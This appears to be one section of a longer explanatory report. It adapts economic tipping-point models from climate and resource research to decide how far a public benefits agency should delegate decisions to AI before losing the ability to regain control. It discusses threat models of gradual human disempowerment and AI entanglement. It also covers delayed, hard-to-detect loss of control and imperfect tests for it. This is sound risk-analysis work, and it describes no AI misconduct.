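The stopping point of 0.5 applies to an agency that begins below it. Suppose another agency has the same beliefs and the same L of 50, but is already at 0.7 and has verified that it can still take control back. This agency should stay at 0.7. Going back to 0.5 would give up benefits without adding safety. Delegating further would not be worthwhile either, because one more unit of delegation is worth 60 at that level and the premium has risen to 167.

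The same is true at every level from 0.5 to 1. Tsur and Zemel call such a range an equilibrium interval. A decision-maker who starts outside it should move to the nearest end, and one who starts inside it should stay at the same level. Two agencies can therefore be right to stop at different levels simply because one took more risks in the past and was lucky. The bolder agency's success at 0.7 doesn't show that its risks were worth taking, but the other agency might still learn from it if their thresholds are similar.

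The range exists because the premium applies to the next unit of delegation beyond the explored region but not to the last unit within it, so taking that last unit back saves nothing. The agency at 0.7 would stay there even if better software doubled the yearly benefit of delegation. It should go further only once the benefit is about 2.8 times as high. The cautious agency at 0.5 is at the lower end of the range, so any improvement gives it a reason to go a little further. If the benefit doubles, its stopping point moves to 0.65. A decision to stop may therefore need revising when AI improves, even if nobody has learned anything new about the threshold.

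In the hazard-rate model the range shrinks to a single point, because going back does reduce the risk. That point depends on how much the yearly risk rises with each further step. Tsur and Zemel show that if the risk is the same at every level, a fixed loss of any size has no effect on how far to go. If the event would end all use of the aquifer, a constant risk even justifies pumping more, because the water may be useless tomorrow. An official who believes that the risk of losing control is the same whatever the agency does could reason in the same way, so it is important to check that belief.

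### When an agency cannot stand still

An agency can stay at the edge of the explored region only if it can control the quantity that triggers the crossing. Lemoine and Traeger compared two versions of their climate model. When temperature responds immediately to carbon dioxide, the best plan holds temperature at the highest level already reached for most of the next century. When temperature lags, the best plan has no such plateau. Temperature peaks only after carbon dioxide has started to fall, and holding it there would require raising emissions again, which is usually not worthwhile. Each year's emissions also have little effect on the next year's temperature, so the immediate risk restrains emissions less. The threshold then influences policy mostly through crossings that today's emissions could cause later.

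Lost human capacity probably lags behind delegation in a similar way. Suppose an agency moves to a delegation level of 0.5, and each year its lost capacity closes a tenth of the gap between its current value and 0.5. After nine years, lost capacity has reached only about 0.3. If the threshold lies in lost capacity, nine years without trouble at a delegation level of 0.5 show only that a loss of 0.3 is safe. To keep the loss from growing further, the agency would have to cut delegation to 0.3.

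Capacity might also keep falling for as long as people delegate anything. The agency is then like Kemp's eater, because each year of benefits uses up part of a stock of unknown size. If the hazard is rising, the agency should eventually delegate less each year. Training new caseworkers restores capacity, as rain refills an aquifer. If the agency trains as many people as it loses, it can hold its capacity steady, and the range of resting points returns.

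### Random fluctuations

Even without a lag, chance events can move an agency past a level it meant to keep. A supplier's update may give the software more authority than anyone intended, or several experienced caseworkers may resign in the same month. In *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026) work out what to do when the stock fluctuates at random. In their model, a manager draws on a reserve that tips at some unknown low level, leaving a poorer resource. The best decision depends on the current reserve and its record low. While the reserve is above its record low, there is no immediate danger of tipping and nothing to learn about the threshold.

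If the record low is already deep enough, the manager should let the reserve recover and take only what rises above a ceiling. The gap between the record low and the ceiling is a buffer against bad luck. The equivalent for a benefits agency would be to delegate somewhat less than the most it has safely tried.

If the reserve has never been very low, drawing it down quickly may be worthwhile. How to do so depends on how much the manager would want to keep after tipping. A manager who would then draw the reserve down at least as far anyway can take the whole amount at once, because overshooting the threshold causes no regret. If the manager would want to keep more, it would be better to draw the reserve down continuously and stop when tipping occurs, because a single large withdrawal could go too far.

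In that last case, Décamps and colleagues prove that no optimal policy exists. Drawing down faster is always slightly better because it wastes less time, but an instant withdrawal is worse because the manager cannot stop partway through. A fast enough withdrawal can get as close as desired to the best possible result but never reach it, which matters little in practice. Noticing the tipping in time is a more serious difficulty, as it is with any attempt to limit overshoot.

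## How large the precautionary premium is in calibrated models

Applying the stopping rule requires figures for the hazard and the loss. The benefits agency's figures are invented, but climate economists have estimated both for the climate, using models calibrated to measurements and expert judgement. They usually report the result through the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The best carbon tax equals this value. The climate equivalent of the precautionary premium is how much higher that tax is when the model includes a possible tipping point.

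Most of this work builds on DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and climate. In the standard version, damage rises smoothly with warming and is reversible.

### Thresholds at unknown temperatures

Lemoine and Traeger added one tipping point at a time to DICE. The policymaker in their model knows what the tipping point would do but not which temperature would trigger it. One type of tipping point makes the climate more sensitive, so that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the world by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. The other cuts the rate at which oceans, soils and forests absorb carbon dioxide by 25%, 50% or 75%.

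Without a tipping point, the best tax for 2015 was about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The strongest tipping point affecting climate sensitivity raised it to $13.50, and the strongest one affecting carbon absorption raised it to $14. Peak warming on the best path fell from 3.3°C to 2.8°C in the first case and to 3.0°C in the second.

The tipping point that affected the 2015 tax more thus affected peak warming less, because the harm from each depends differently on when it occurs. If absorption weakens early, stored carbon flows back into the air and does harm even though people have emitted fairly little. If sensitivity rises early, policymakers can still limit the damage by cutting emissions sharply, but not once the air holds a lot of carbon dioxide. The extra tax for the sensitivity tipping point therefore grows over the century.

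These results also depend on the prior, which in the main case puts the threshold below 4.27°C. When Lemoine and Traeger assumed a threshold below 3°C, the strong tipping points raised the 2015 tax to as much as $16.50, and warming peaked just above 2.5°C. When they widened the prior, the tax fell back towards $10. Different beliefs about where the threshold lies could therefore reduce the surcharge from 65% towards zero, even if the tipping point would do the same damage.

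In *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), Lemoine and Traeger combined three tipping points, each with its own unknown threshold. Including them nearly doubled the optimal carbon tax and lowered peak warming under the optimal policy by about 1°C. It also raised the cost of delaying that policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

An earlier draft, *Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (2014), breaks the increase down. The 2015 tax rose from $5.70 to $11. The third tipping point, which makes economic damage grow faster with temperature, added $2.40, the sensitivity tipping point added $1.50, and the absorption one added $1.10. Together, the three added only about 5% more than the sum of these amounts in 2015, but 30% more by 2050. Crossing one threshold makes crossing the others more likely, but a tax that helps to avoid one also helps to avoid the rest, so these two effects partly cancel.

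The starting tax was only $5.70 because Lemoine and Traeger had removed a rough allowance for catastrophes from DICE to avoid counting them twice. That allowance made up about half of the model's damage at 1°C of warming, so some of the near-doubling comes from the lower starting point. Someone assessing AI could double-count by including an allowance for unforeseen disasters in the ordinary harms of a step and then adding a precautionary premium.

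### Yearly hazards

*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek 2017; a version was later published as Cai and Lontzek 2019) instead uses a hazard-rate model, in which each degree of warming adds about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly chance of tipping. After tipping, the damage builds up in stages over about 50 years and reaches 5% of world output on average. On the best path there is roughly a 75% chance that nothing tips before 2150, yet the possibility of tipping raises the social cost of carbon in 2005 from $26 to $51 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

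Cai and colleagues attribute part of this large effect to the value of insurance. Ordinary warming damage is proportional to output, so it is greatest when the economy is doing well and people can most easily bear it. Damage from tipping depends little on the state of the economy. In their calculations, the implied discount rate is 3.7% for ordinary damage and 2.4% when they include tipping. At the lower rate, the present value of a constant annual loss that lasts forever is about 54% higher.

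The result varies widely with the model's assumptions. With the same attitudes to risk, the social cost was about $31 for a small, slow and unlikely loss, and $126 for a large, fast and likelier one. When economic growth was uncertain, the cost was $17 without tipping and $34 with it. Tipping alone gave $51, so an assessor cannot simply add up surcharges for different kinds of risk.

Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, explains that the cost drops as soon as tipping starts, even if most of the damage is decades away, because cutting emissions can no longer prevent or delay the tipping. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, by contrast, crossing the sensitivity threshold makes emission cuts more urgent, since each tonne emitted then causes more warming. Similarly, whether a society that had lost control to AI should still resist further delegation would depend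 on whether that delegation made its position worse.

*Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016) reports the largest increase, a nearly eightfold rise in the social cost of carbon. Its model combines five interacting tipping points with more realistic attitudes to risk. Some of the increase comes from those attitudes rather than from the tipping points.

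Estimates based more closely on physical processes tend to be lower. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found 52 papers on the subject, 21 of them with a geophysical basis, and combined eight tipping points in one model. Some, such as thawing permafrost, develop gradually, while others become more likely to occur as temperature rises. Together the eight raise the expected social cost of carbon by about 25%. Two of them lower it slightly, including a weaker Atlantic circulation, which reduces damaging warming in some countries.

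When Dietz and colleagues allowed for all the uncertainties in their model, tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by 43% on average, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 186%. The cost at least doubled in about one run in ten. They took emissions as given and did not calculate a best policy, so their result measures the extra harm from emissions, not how much people should cut them. In *Reply to Keen et al* (2022), they agreed with critics that their figures are probably too low, partly because economists have not yet modelled some tipping points and some of their effects.

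The table gives the main results in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. Cai and colleagues reported theirs per tonne of carbon, which makes their figures 44/12 times as large.

| Model | How tipping happens | Cost or best tax without tipping | With tipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger, one tipping point | Unknown threshold | $10 | $13.50–14 |
| Lemoine and Traeger, three tipping points | Unknown thresholds | $5.70 | $11 |
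| Cai and colleagues, one tipping point | Yearly hazard | $26 | $51 |
| *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, five tipping points | Yearly hazards | $15 | $116, including changed attitudes to risk |
| Dietz and colleagues, eight tipping points | Mixture | $52 | $65 |

The hazard-rate models give larger increases than the unknown-threshold models, but they also assume different losses and attitudes to risk, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from the type of model. The dollar amounts for 2015 are also out of date. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents the 2023 version of DICE, puts the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $50 under the best policy and $76 if policy has to keep warming below 2°C. The second figure treats the limit as known and fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about where the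 threshold is.

*Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) proposes a tax that depends partly on how close the climate is to tipping. This approach has the same limitation, because a government could follow the rule only if it had an estimate of that distance.

### When the probabilities are guesses

All these models need a probability of tipping, and nobody knows it well. People often dislike a risk more when its odds are poorly known, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Lemoine and Traeger represented it with what economists call a smooth model. If h is the chance of crossing the threshold, V₀ the value of the future without crossing and V₁ its value after crossing, an ambiguity-averse policymaker values the future at:

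f⁻¹[(1 − h) f(V₀) + h f(V₁)]

The function f converts each value into a score. The policymaker averages the scores, and f⁻¹ converts the average back into a value. If f is a straight line, the result is the ordinary average. If f flattens at high values, a loss lowers the score more than an equal gain raises it, so a bad outcome reduces the result more than it reduces the ordinary average.

Suppose the future is worth 100 to the benefits agency if it keeps control and 25 if it loses control, and f is the square root. Without ambiguity aversion, the agency would give up 0.75 to remove one percentage point of risk, which is one percent of the 75 lost if it loses control. With ambiguity aversion, it would give up about 1 when the risk is close to zero, a third more. It would give up 0.75 when the risk is around 50% and 0.60 when the risk is around 80%.

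Ambiguity aversion can make people less willing to pay for safety when a risk is large. If the agency will probably lose control anyway, spending money to slightly improve its chances leaves it poorer if it does lose control, the outcome it most wants to soften, so it may prefer to keep the money for that outcome. Lemoine and Traeger show that, in general, ambiguity aversion raises the value of reducing a small enough risk and can lower the value of reducing a large one.

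Ambiguity aversion also affects the second part of their calculation, the extra harm that emissions do after the threshold is crossed. In the climate model, this effect often lowered the tax. But the yearly chance of crossing was so small that the first effect was stronger, so ambiguity aversion always raised the tax overall.

Ambiguity aversion raised the carbon tax only slightly in Lemoine and Traeger's model. They measured this aversion on a scale where 2 means none, and tested values up to 100. For comparison, Cai and colleagues report that most studies put ordinary risk aversion between 2 and 10. Even at 100, the tax was only 6% higher in 2015 for tipping points of medium strength. By 2050 it was 12% higher for the climate sensitivity tipping point and 7% higher for the carbon absorption one. *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), their later paper on the subject, also found only a small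 increase.

Ambiguity aversion could still matter substantially for AI, because when the risk is small, its effect grows with the size of the loss. In the square-root example, it raised the value of safety by a third because the agency stood to lose three quarters of everything it valued. If the loss were only 5%, the increase would be about 1%. A finding from climate models with moderate losses is therefore weak evidence about a loss of control that might be far worse.

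The formula also contains only one probability, so an agency whose experts all say 1% would get the same answer as one whose experts are evenly split between 0% and 2%, as long as both agencies treated the probability as poorly known. To account for disagreement among experts, officials would need to apply the function f to each expert's forecast separately.

A worst-case rule is simpler and more extreme. The decision-maker considers every probability that seems reasonable and acts on the worst. Suppose the benefits agency's experts put the chance of crossing the threshold anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100. With a $10 billion loss, the premium is between $1 million and $100 million. Under a worst-case rule, the agency uses the $100 million figure, so it should refuse a step that saves $15 million. The most pessimistic expert's estimate determines the decision, however many others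 disagree, so the main argument becomes which estimates are reasonable.

Planning for the worst case of one risk can reduce caution about another. In a version of Cai and colleagues' model with uncertain growth and no tipping, an infinitely risk-averse policymaker plans as if productivity will fall every year. If people strongly prefer steady consumption, the policymaker saves more for the bad times and also spends more on the climate, and the social cost of carbon roughly doubles, from $10 to $21. If people are more willing to let consumption vary from year to year, the social cost of carbon falls by about half, from $26 to $12. Similarly, an agency that feared a staffing crisis above all else might delegate more to AI.

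### Why the climate premium does not transfer to AI

The 40% surcharge in Lemoine and Traeger's strongest case can't be applied to delegating to AI. It measures the risk of tipping relative to the ordinary damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, and delegation has no equivalent of that damage.

Suppose that letting the software decide claims alone saves the benefits agency $15 million and has ordinary costs of $5 million. The precautionary premium for this step was $20 million in the original example, four times the ordinary costs, so the step isn't worth taking. A 40% surcharge on the ordinary costs would add only $2 million and make the step seem clearly worthwhile. If better testing then cut the ordinary costs to $1 million, the surcharge would shrink to $400,000 even though the threshold risk had not changed.

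The hazards also differ. Ambiguity aversion increased caution in the climate model, where the yearly risks are small, but it could reduce caution in an agency that takes large and very risky steps.

The greatest difference is in the size of the loss. Cai and colleagues assume an average loss of 5% of output, and even within their model the premium doesn't grow in proportion to the loss. In a case with a higher hazard and fast damage, they quadrupled the loss from 2.5% of output to 10%, and the part of the social cost of carbon due to tipping rose more than fivefold, from about $16 to $88. Extending that relationship to the loss of everything people value would be little better than guessing.

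People also disagree about whether losing control would be bad. Someone who expects AI-run institutions to be fairer and more competent than human ones would set L below zero, which makes the premium a reason to delegate more. Someone who expects people to stay comfortable but lose their political influence might treat the loss as moderate, or as very large if they value self-government for its own sake. If losing control led to human extinction, L would be the value of the whole human future.

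Suppose a step would permanently raise the value of the future by 1%. If losing control would cost 5% of that value, the step is worth taking only if the chance of crossing the threshold is below 20%. If it would cost all of that value, the chance must be below 1%. If L is negative, meaning that losing control would raise the value of the future, the step is worth taking whatever the chance of crossing. Disagreement about L can therefore matter more than any plausible disagreement about the shape of the prior.

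The acceptable risk is far lower if the benefit is temporary, for example because waiting would bring the same 1% improvement ten years later. At a discount rate of 4%, getting the improvement ten years sooner adds about 0.3% to the value of the future. If crossing the threshold means a total loss, the step is worth taking only when the chance of crossing is below about one in 300. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the limit is about one in 10,000. People who care most about future generations can therefore arrive at very large premiums without assuming that loss of control is likely, provided they think delay would only postpone the benefits.

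An assessor can still use a method from the climate work, which is to calculate the best policy with and without a threshold and take the difference as the premium. But the finding that premiums for separate thresholds roughly add up may not apply to AI. Lemoine and Traeger's tipping points interacted only weakly at first, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on strong links between the economy, culture and the state. If losing control in one area makes it much harder to keep control in the others, the premium for the first loss should include that extra risk.

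### Economic models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model AI adoption directly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, many sectors can switch to a more productive technology that might turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and returning to the old technology may be difficult once industries depend on the new one. They find that the best adoption path is gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later.

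Acemoglu and Lensman also find, paradoxically, that faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Rapid improvement then increases the damage from a disaster as well as the benefits, so it is worth waiting for more evidence. They defend the assumption that damage rises with productivity by arguing that more capable AI would do more harm if someone misused it or if it posed an existential risk.

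In the earlier example, doubling the yearly benefit of delegation with L unchanged moved the stopping point from 0.5 to 0.65. If the better software also doubled L, the stopping point would remain at 0.5. If L more than doubled, an agency that had not yet reached 0.5 should stop sooner than it had planned.

Firms may adopt AI too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) likewise concludes that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with AI's risks in the best way for society, and compares forms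 of regulation when people are uncertain about the risks and disagree about how likely they are.

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, challenges the case for delay by changing the assumption about how people learn. If the harms of AI show up only when people use it, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and the evidence sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans finds that the case for faster adoption is stronger if people can reverse it.

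The benefits agency example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose officials think the next step is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a one-in-250 chance of crossing the threshold. The average premium of $20 million exceeds the $15 million saving, so they should refuse the step if they have to decide now. But if a year of outside research would settle which view is right, they should wait. Waiting gives them a 50% chance of learning that the step is safe and gaining $14.4 million in today's money, so it is worth $7.2 million. This reasoning resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay.

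Now suppose that the agency could settle the question only by using the software. If it could undo a failed trial for $2 million, it should start at once, with an expected gain of $6.5 million. Gans's argument works well in this kind of case. But if the trial could cross the irreversible threshold, the agency would bear the whole risk before learning anything, with an expected loss of $5 million. Learning by doing is therefore a good reason to hurry when people can see and correct the harms, such as wrongly refused claims, but a poor one when hurrying could take them past a threshold they can't cross back over.

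Charles Jones has studied the most extreme form of the trade-off. Gans (2024) describes Jones's 2023 work as an analysis of when it is best to use AI that might pose an existential risk. That is a different question from how much delegation would leave people unable to take back control.

Acemoglu and Lensman use "damage threshold" for a value they calculate from society's beliefs and the technology's productivity, not for a hidden level of delegation at which control fails. None of these works on AI adoption provides a calibrated threshold premium for delegation, and the climate models can't provide the hazard or loss needed to calculate one. An agency that wants a figure has to estimate both the hazard and the loss for its own case, and the result will be no more reliable than the weaker estimate.

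## Allowing for harm that shows only years after the threshold is crossed

An agency with good estimates of the hazard and the loss can still go wrong if it assumes it would notice losing control immediately. Suppose the benefits agency lets its software decide claims alone and stops training caseworkers. For years, claims go through on time, and a few older employees still know how to judge a difficult case. Then a court orders the agency to redo 50,000 decisions by hand, and nobody can do it. The harm began with the order, but the agency had crossed the threshold perhaps ten years earlier, when it could no longer rebuild its workforce quickly enough to be useful.

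Ecologists call a similar delay an extinction debt. After people break up a habitat, some species can no longer survive there in the long run, although the last of them may take decades or centuries to disappear. Loss of control to AI could be as hard to date. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that, at the scale of humanity, such a loss need not be a single, distinct failure.

Gopalan and Honnappa (2026), in *Averting 'Gravity'*, show how a delay of this kind can arise in low Earth orbit. Satellites steer around debris, but they dodge a smaller share of it as fragments multiply. In the model, once the launch rate passes a tipping point, the orbit can no longer settle at a low level of debris. The fragment count still stays near its old level for a while before it jumps, so the orbit looks healthy. If operators raise the launch rate eight times more slowly, this delay lasts about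 twice as long, although the launch rate overshoots its limit by only a quarter as much. Gopalan and Honnappa conclude that operators should watch the launch rate, because the debris count responds too late. By the same reasoning, an agency should watch how much it delegates to AI and how much capacity it has lost, since a count of disasters could stay at zero long after the threshold is crossed.

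### The legacy of past steps

In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, forthcoming in *The Review of Economic Studies*, Liski and Salanié build this delay into the unknown-threshold model. Crossing the threshold guarantees a catastrophe after a random delay. The planner sees the catastrophe when it happens but never sees the crossing. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice, who can still turn back after the first crack. The damage depends on how far the skater is from the shore when the ice breaks.

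The planner keeps track of the legacy, which is the probability that past steps have already crossed the threshold although no harm has yet appeared. Let m be the highest delegation level tried so far, T(S) the date at which delegation passed level S, and α the chance per year that harm arrives once the agency has crossed. The average delay is then 1/α years. The probability, judged from the original prior, of reaching date t without harm is:

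p(t) = 1 − F(m) + ∫ e^(−α(t − T(S))) f(S) dS, taken over all S below m

The term 1 − F(m) covers the case in which the threshold lies above everything the agency has tried, so no harm can be on its way. The integral covers the thresholds that the agency has passed, each weighted by the chance that its harm has not yet arrived. The legacy is the second part's share of the total:

π(t) = 1 − [1 − F(m)] / p(t)

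Suppose an agency jumps from 0 to 0.5, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the average delay is 20 years, so α is 0.05. On the day of the jump, the legacy is 50%. After ten years without harm, the integral has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.30, so the legacy is 0.30 out of 0.80, or 38%. It falls to 27% after 20 years without harm and 12% after 40, and takes 59 years to drop below 5%.

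A good record is therefore stronger evidence when harm would come quickly. After ten years without visible harm, the legacy would fall to 12% if the average delay were five years, but only to 48% if it were a century.

The legacy also depends on how an agency reached its current level. An agency that climbed steadily to 0.5 over the last ten years has a legacy of 44%, compared with 27% for one that did so over fifty years, because harm from the slower agency's early steps would probably have appeared by now. Neither has had an incident, so anyone comparing only their current procedures and records would rate them as equally safe.

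Multiplying the legacy by α gives the chance that harm arrives in the coming year. This is about 2.5% just after the jump and about 0.6% after 40 years without harm. An agency that has stopped delegating more still faces a continuing risk, as in the hazard-rate model, but the risk falls as years pass without harm. Liski and Salanié treat the two older models as opposite extremes of their own model. With no delay, the legacy is always zero and a level held without harm is safe, as in the unknown-threshold model. If the legacy is fixed at 100%, the catastrophe is certain to come and only its date is unknown, which is how they interpret hazard-rate models.

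The steady decline in the legacy depends on assuming, for convenience, that harm is equally likely to arrive in any year after the crossing, but delegation may not work that way. If harm always came exactly 20 years after the crossing, when the last trained caseworkers retired, 19 quiet years would leave the legacy at 50% and a twentieth would bring it to zero. An assessor who expects existing staff to hide the problem until they leave should give the agency hardly any credit for quiet years before then.

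Delay also weakens Gans's argument for adopting AI faster to discover its harms sooner. With an average delay of 20 years, a one-year trial that crossed the threshold would show no harm about 95% of the time. A slow rollout like the one Acemoglu and Lensman favour has the same problem if it is slow by software industry standards but much faster than the harm appears.

### Borrowed time

Harm that comes later costs less in present value. In an earlier version of the work, Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, describe a planner who has crossed the threshold as enjoying life on "borrowed time". With a discount rate of r, the random delay multiplies the loss by α/(α + r). At a 5% discount rate and an average delay of 20 years, the factor is one half. (A delay of exactly 20 years would give 0.37. The average is higher because some of the harm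 comes early and so weighs more.)

For an agency that knows its past steps were safe, the no-delay stopping rule changes only by this factor. In the running example, where the loss is 50 and one more unit of delegation is worth 200(1 − d), the rule becomes:

200(1 − d) = ½ × 50 / (1 − d), so d = 0.65

Without a delay, the agency would stop at 0.5. Delay alone therefore leads it to go further, even though delay changes neither the probability that the threshold lies within a given step nor the damage that crossing it eventually does.

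Delay also makes the stopping point depend on the discount rate again. In the no-delay model, a permanent annual loss of 2.5 gave a stopping point of 0.5 at any discount rate. When that loss begins after an average of 20 years, the stopping point is 0.65 at a discount rate of 5% and 0.54 at 1%. The delay therefore hardly raises the stopping point for someone who gives the interests of future people almost the same weight as those of people alive today.

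### What a likely crossing does to the best plan

An agency is rarely sure that its past steps were safe. If it may already have crossed the threshold, one more step has two possible costs, and the rule for when to stop going further is:

b′(d) / r = α/(α + r) × [(1 − π) × λL + π × L′]

If the agency has not yet crossed the threshold, which has probability 1 − π, the step could take it across, with an expected loss of λL. If it has already crossed, the step can't take it across again but can still make the coming harm worse by L′, the amount the loss grows for each unit of delegation in place when the harm arrives.

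Liski and Salanié use this to calculate the level at which the agency should stop if it is certain that it has not crossed the threshold (π = 0) and the best level if it is certain that it has (π = 1). Which level is higher determines whether a higher legacy is a reason to go further or to pull back. The table gives both levels for the running example under four assumptions about the loss, each of which gives a loss of 50 at a delegation level of 0.5.

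| Loss, depending on the delegation level when harm arrives | Stopping point if the agency has certainly not crossed | Best level if it certainly has | A higher legacy favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same at every level | 0.65 | 1 | Going further |
| Proportional to the level | 0.61 | 0.75 | Going further |
| Proportional to the square of the level | 0.59 | 0.50 | Pulling back first |
| Proportional to the cube of the level | 0.57 | 0.43 | Pulling back first |

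The second row is surprising because a higher legacy is still a reason to go further, even though halving delegation before the harm arrives would halve the loss. The advice changes only if pulling back reduces the harm quite strongly. More exactly, the percentage by which each small step increases the loss has to exceed the percentage chance that the step crosses the threshold.

Their first theorem covers cases where pulling back does little good. If the agency starts low enough, delegation only rises, then stops somewhere between the two levels. The higher the legacy when it stops, the higher the level at which it stops. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. When the loss is the same at every level, an agency whose legacy is 50% when it stops should stop at 0.75 instead of 0.65. An agency that starts at 0 and can move instantly should jump to about 0.88, because it learns nothing on the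 way and each further step is more likely than the last to no longer matter. Guillouet and Martimort (2024), in *Acting in the Darkness*, get a similar result in a model where crossing the threshold raises the yearly chance of catastrophe.

Fatalism can be extreme in Liski and Salanié's version about carbon budgets, where each tonne of emissions brings the same benefit. If the legacy of past emissions is below a critical level, the planner should emit as fast as possible up to some limit and then stop. If it is above that level, the planner should never stop, which makes the catastrophe certain. Two planners who disagree modestly about what past emissions have already done can therefore disagree about whether to limit emissions at all.

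The second theorem covers cases in which pulling back reduces the harm considerably. Here, a high legacy makes the agency more cautious at first. It lowers delegation, then raises it again as years without harm make a past crossing less likely. Suppose the agency has just jumped from 0 to 0.6, the loss grows with the cube of the delegation level, and the agency can change that level freely. The legacy is then 60%, and the best plan is to drop to 0.48 at once and climb gradually, returning to 0.6 after about 33 years without harm. Returning adds no risk of crossing, because the agency has already tried those levels. It should not go beyond 0.6, because an agency with no legacy should stop at 0.57.

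Under this theorem, if the agency stays free of harm, the legacy does not change the agency's final level of delegation. It affects only how far the agency reduces delegation and for how long. Under the first theorem, the legacy can raise delegation permanently.

Liski and Salanié illustrate both theorems with a pandemic, in which too many infections at once might collapse the health system. A planner who gives most weight to the economy lets infections rise from 32 to 50 units if there is no legacy, and towards 110 if collapse is nearly certain. A planner who gives more weight to lives, and inherits 230 units, imposes a complete lockdown and then relaxes it until infections return to 230. The lockdown lasts longer when the legacy is higher.

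They also suggest that beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden was more lenient than Finland and Norway during COVID-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable, which they interpret as a belief in a high legacy. But the comparison fits only the first theorem. Under the second, a country that thought a collapse was already on its way should have locked down harder than its neighbours. Doubt that lockdowns would work for long can also explain the Swedish view, without a hidden threshold. The example is a reasonable illustration of how beliefs affect policy, but weak evidence for the model.

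### Would pulling back soften a loss of control?

For AI, which theorem applies depends on whether pulling back and keeping more human capacity would reduce the harm people suffer from a loss of control already under way.

Some precautions would probably still help the benefits agency after it had crossed the threshold. If the court order came when caseworkers were still deciding a fifth of the claims, the agency could at least pay the most urgent claimants while it looked for help. Paper records and a payment system that works without the software would also help. The agency would still be past the threshold, since it couldn't return to full human control in a useful time, but fewer people would go without money.

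*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the opposite case, which it calls "irreversible entanglement". Essential infrastructure and markets come to depend on AI so completely that people can't separate them from it without risking collapse. Pulling back could then cause the harm it was supposed to soften, so the fatalistic theorem would apply, at least to a sudden withdrawal. Keeping some human capacity in parallel while leaving the AI running might still help.

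Applying the model to control raises another problem. Liski and Salanié's planner can lower the stock at any time until the catastrophe happens. An agency that has lost control of its claims can usually still give work back to people, because it answers to a government that has not lost control. A whole society might have no such outside help. If losing control means that people can no longer make institutions hand decisions back, they can pull back only before crossing the threshold, when there is no coming harm to soften. The second theorem's advice would be useless to them, and the case for keeping human capacity would rest on what people did before the crossing.

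The fatalistic conclusion needs the same scrutiny. It depends on a high legacy and on the claim that pulling back achieves little, and anyone who profits from further delegation has a reason to exaggerate both. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a high estimated chance of permanent loss doesn't establish that the loss has happened.

In the benefits agency example, letting the software decide alone saves $15 million in present value, or $600,000 a year at a discount rate of 4%. Suppose new managers arrive just after this step, believe it had a one-in-250 chance of crossing the threshold, and regard all earlier steps as safe. Suppose also that going back to human signatures would halve the $10 billion loss if the harm came. With an average delay of 20 years, the chance of harm in the first year is one in 5,000, so going back is worth $1 million that year, which is more than the saving. The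 managers should bring the signatures back for about ten years, until the yearly chance of harm has fallen so far that the saving is worth more than the protection. If the chance of crossing was one in 500, going back would be worth only $500,000 in the first year, and they should leave the software in charge. Both answers ignore the cost of switching, which could easily change such a close decision.

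Going back soon enough may prevent the harm altogether, not just soften it. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a "safe overshoot", in which a system passes its tipping point but returns to its old state because people reverse the pressure quickly enough. Liski and Salanié's model leaves this out, since crossing the threshold always leads to catastrophe. The benefits agency might be able to overshoot safely for the first few years, while the caseworkers it let go still live nearby and remember the rules. If going back in that time would prevent the whole loss, it would be worth about $22 million to the new managers, more than the step saves in total.

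The time available to reverse course is shorter than it seems. Du Plessis and colleagues separate the delay in reaching a decision from the delay before an action takes effect, and both have to fit within the period when reversal still works. If the agency has five years, spends two arguing and needs another four to rehire and retrain, it will finish a year too late. This is more likely when no harm is visible, because managers then have little reason to hurry.

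### Tests that are sometimes wrong

Before harm appears, people can test whether they have crossed the threshold, though any such test will sometimes be wrong. Each year, the agency could decide a sample of claims without the software and compare the results with its old standards. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that long-term studies, or methods like those used to forecast time series, might detect disempowerment before its worst effects.

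Suppose the agency fails its yearly test 60% of the time if it has crossed the threshold and 20% of the time if it has not. A failure then triples the odds that it has crossed, and a pass halves them. If the legacy starts at 50%, a failure raises it to 75% and a pass lowers it to 33%. If harm appears an average of 20 years after the crossing, a single pass on even this rather poor test lowers the legacy as much as 14 years without harm.

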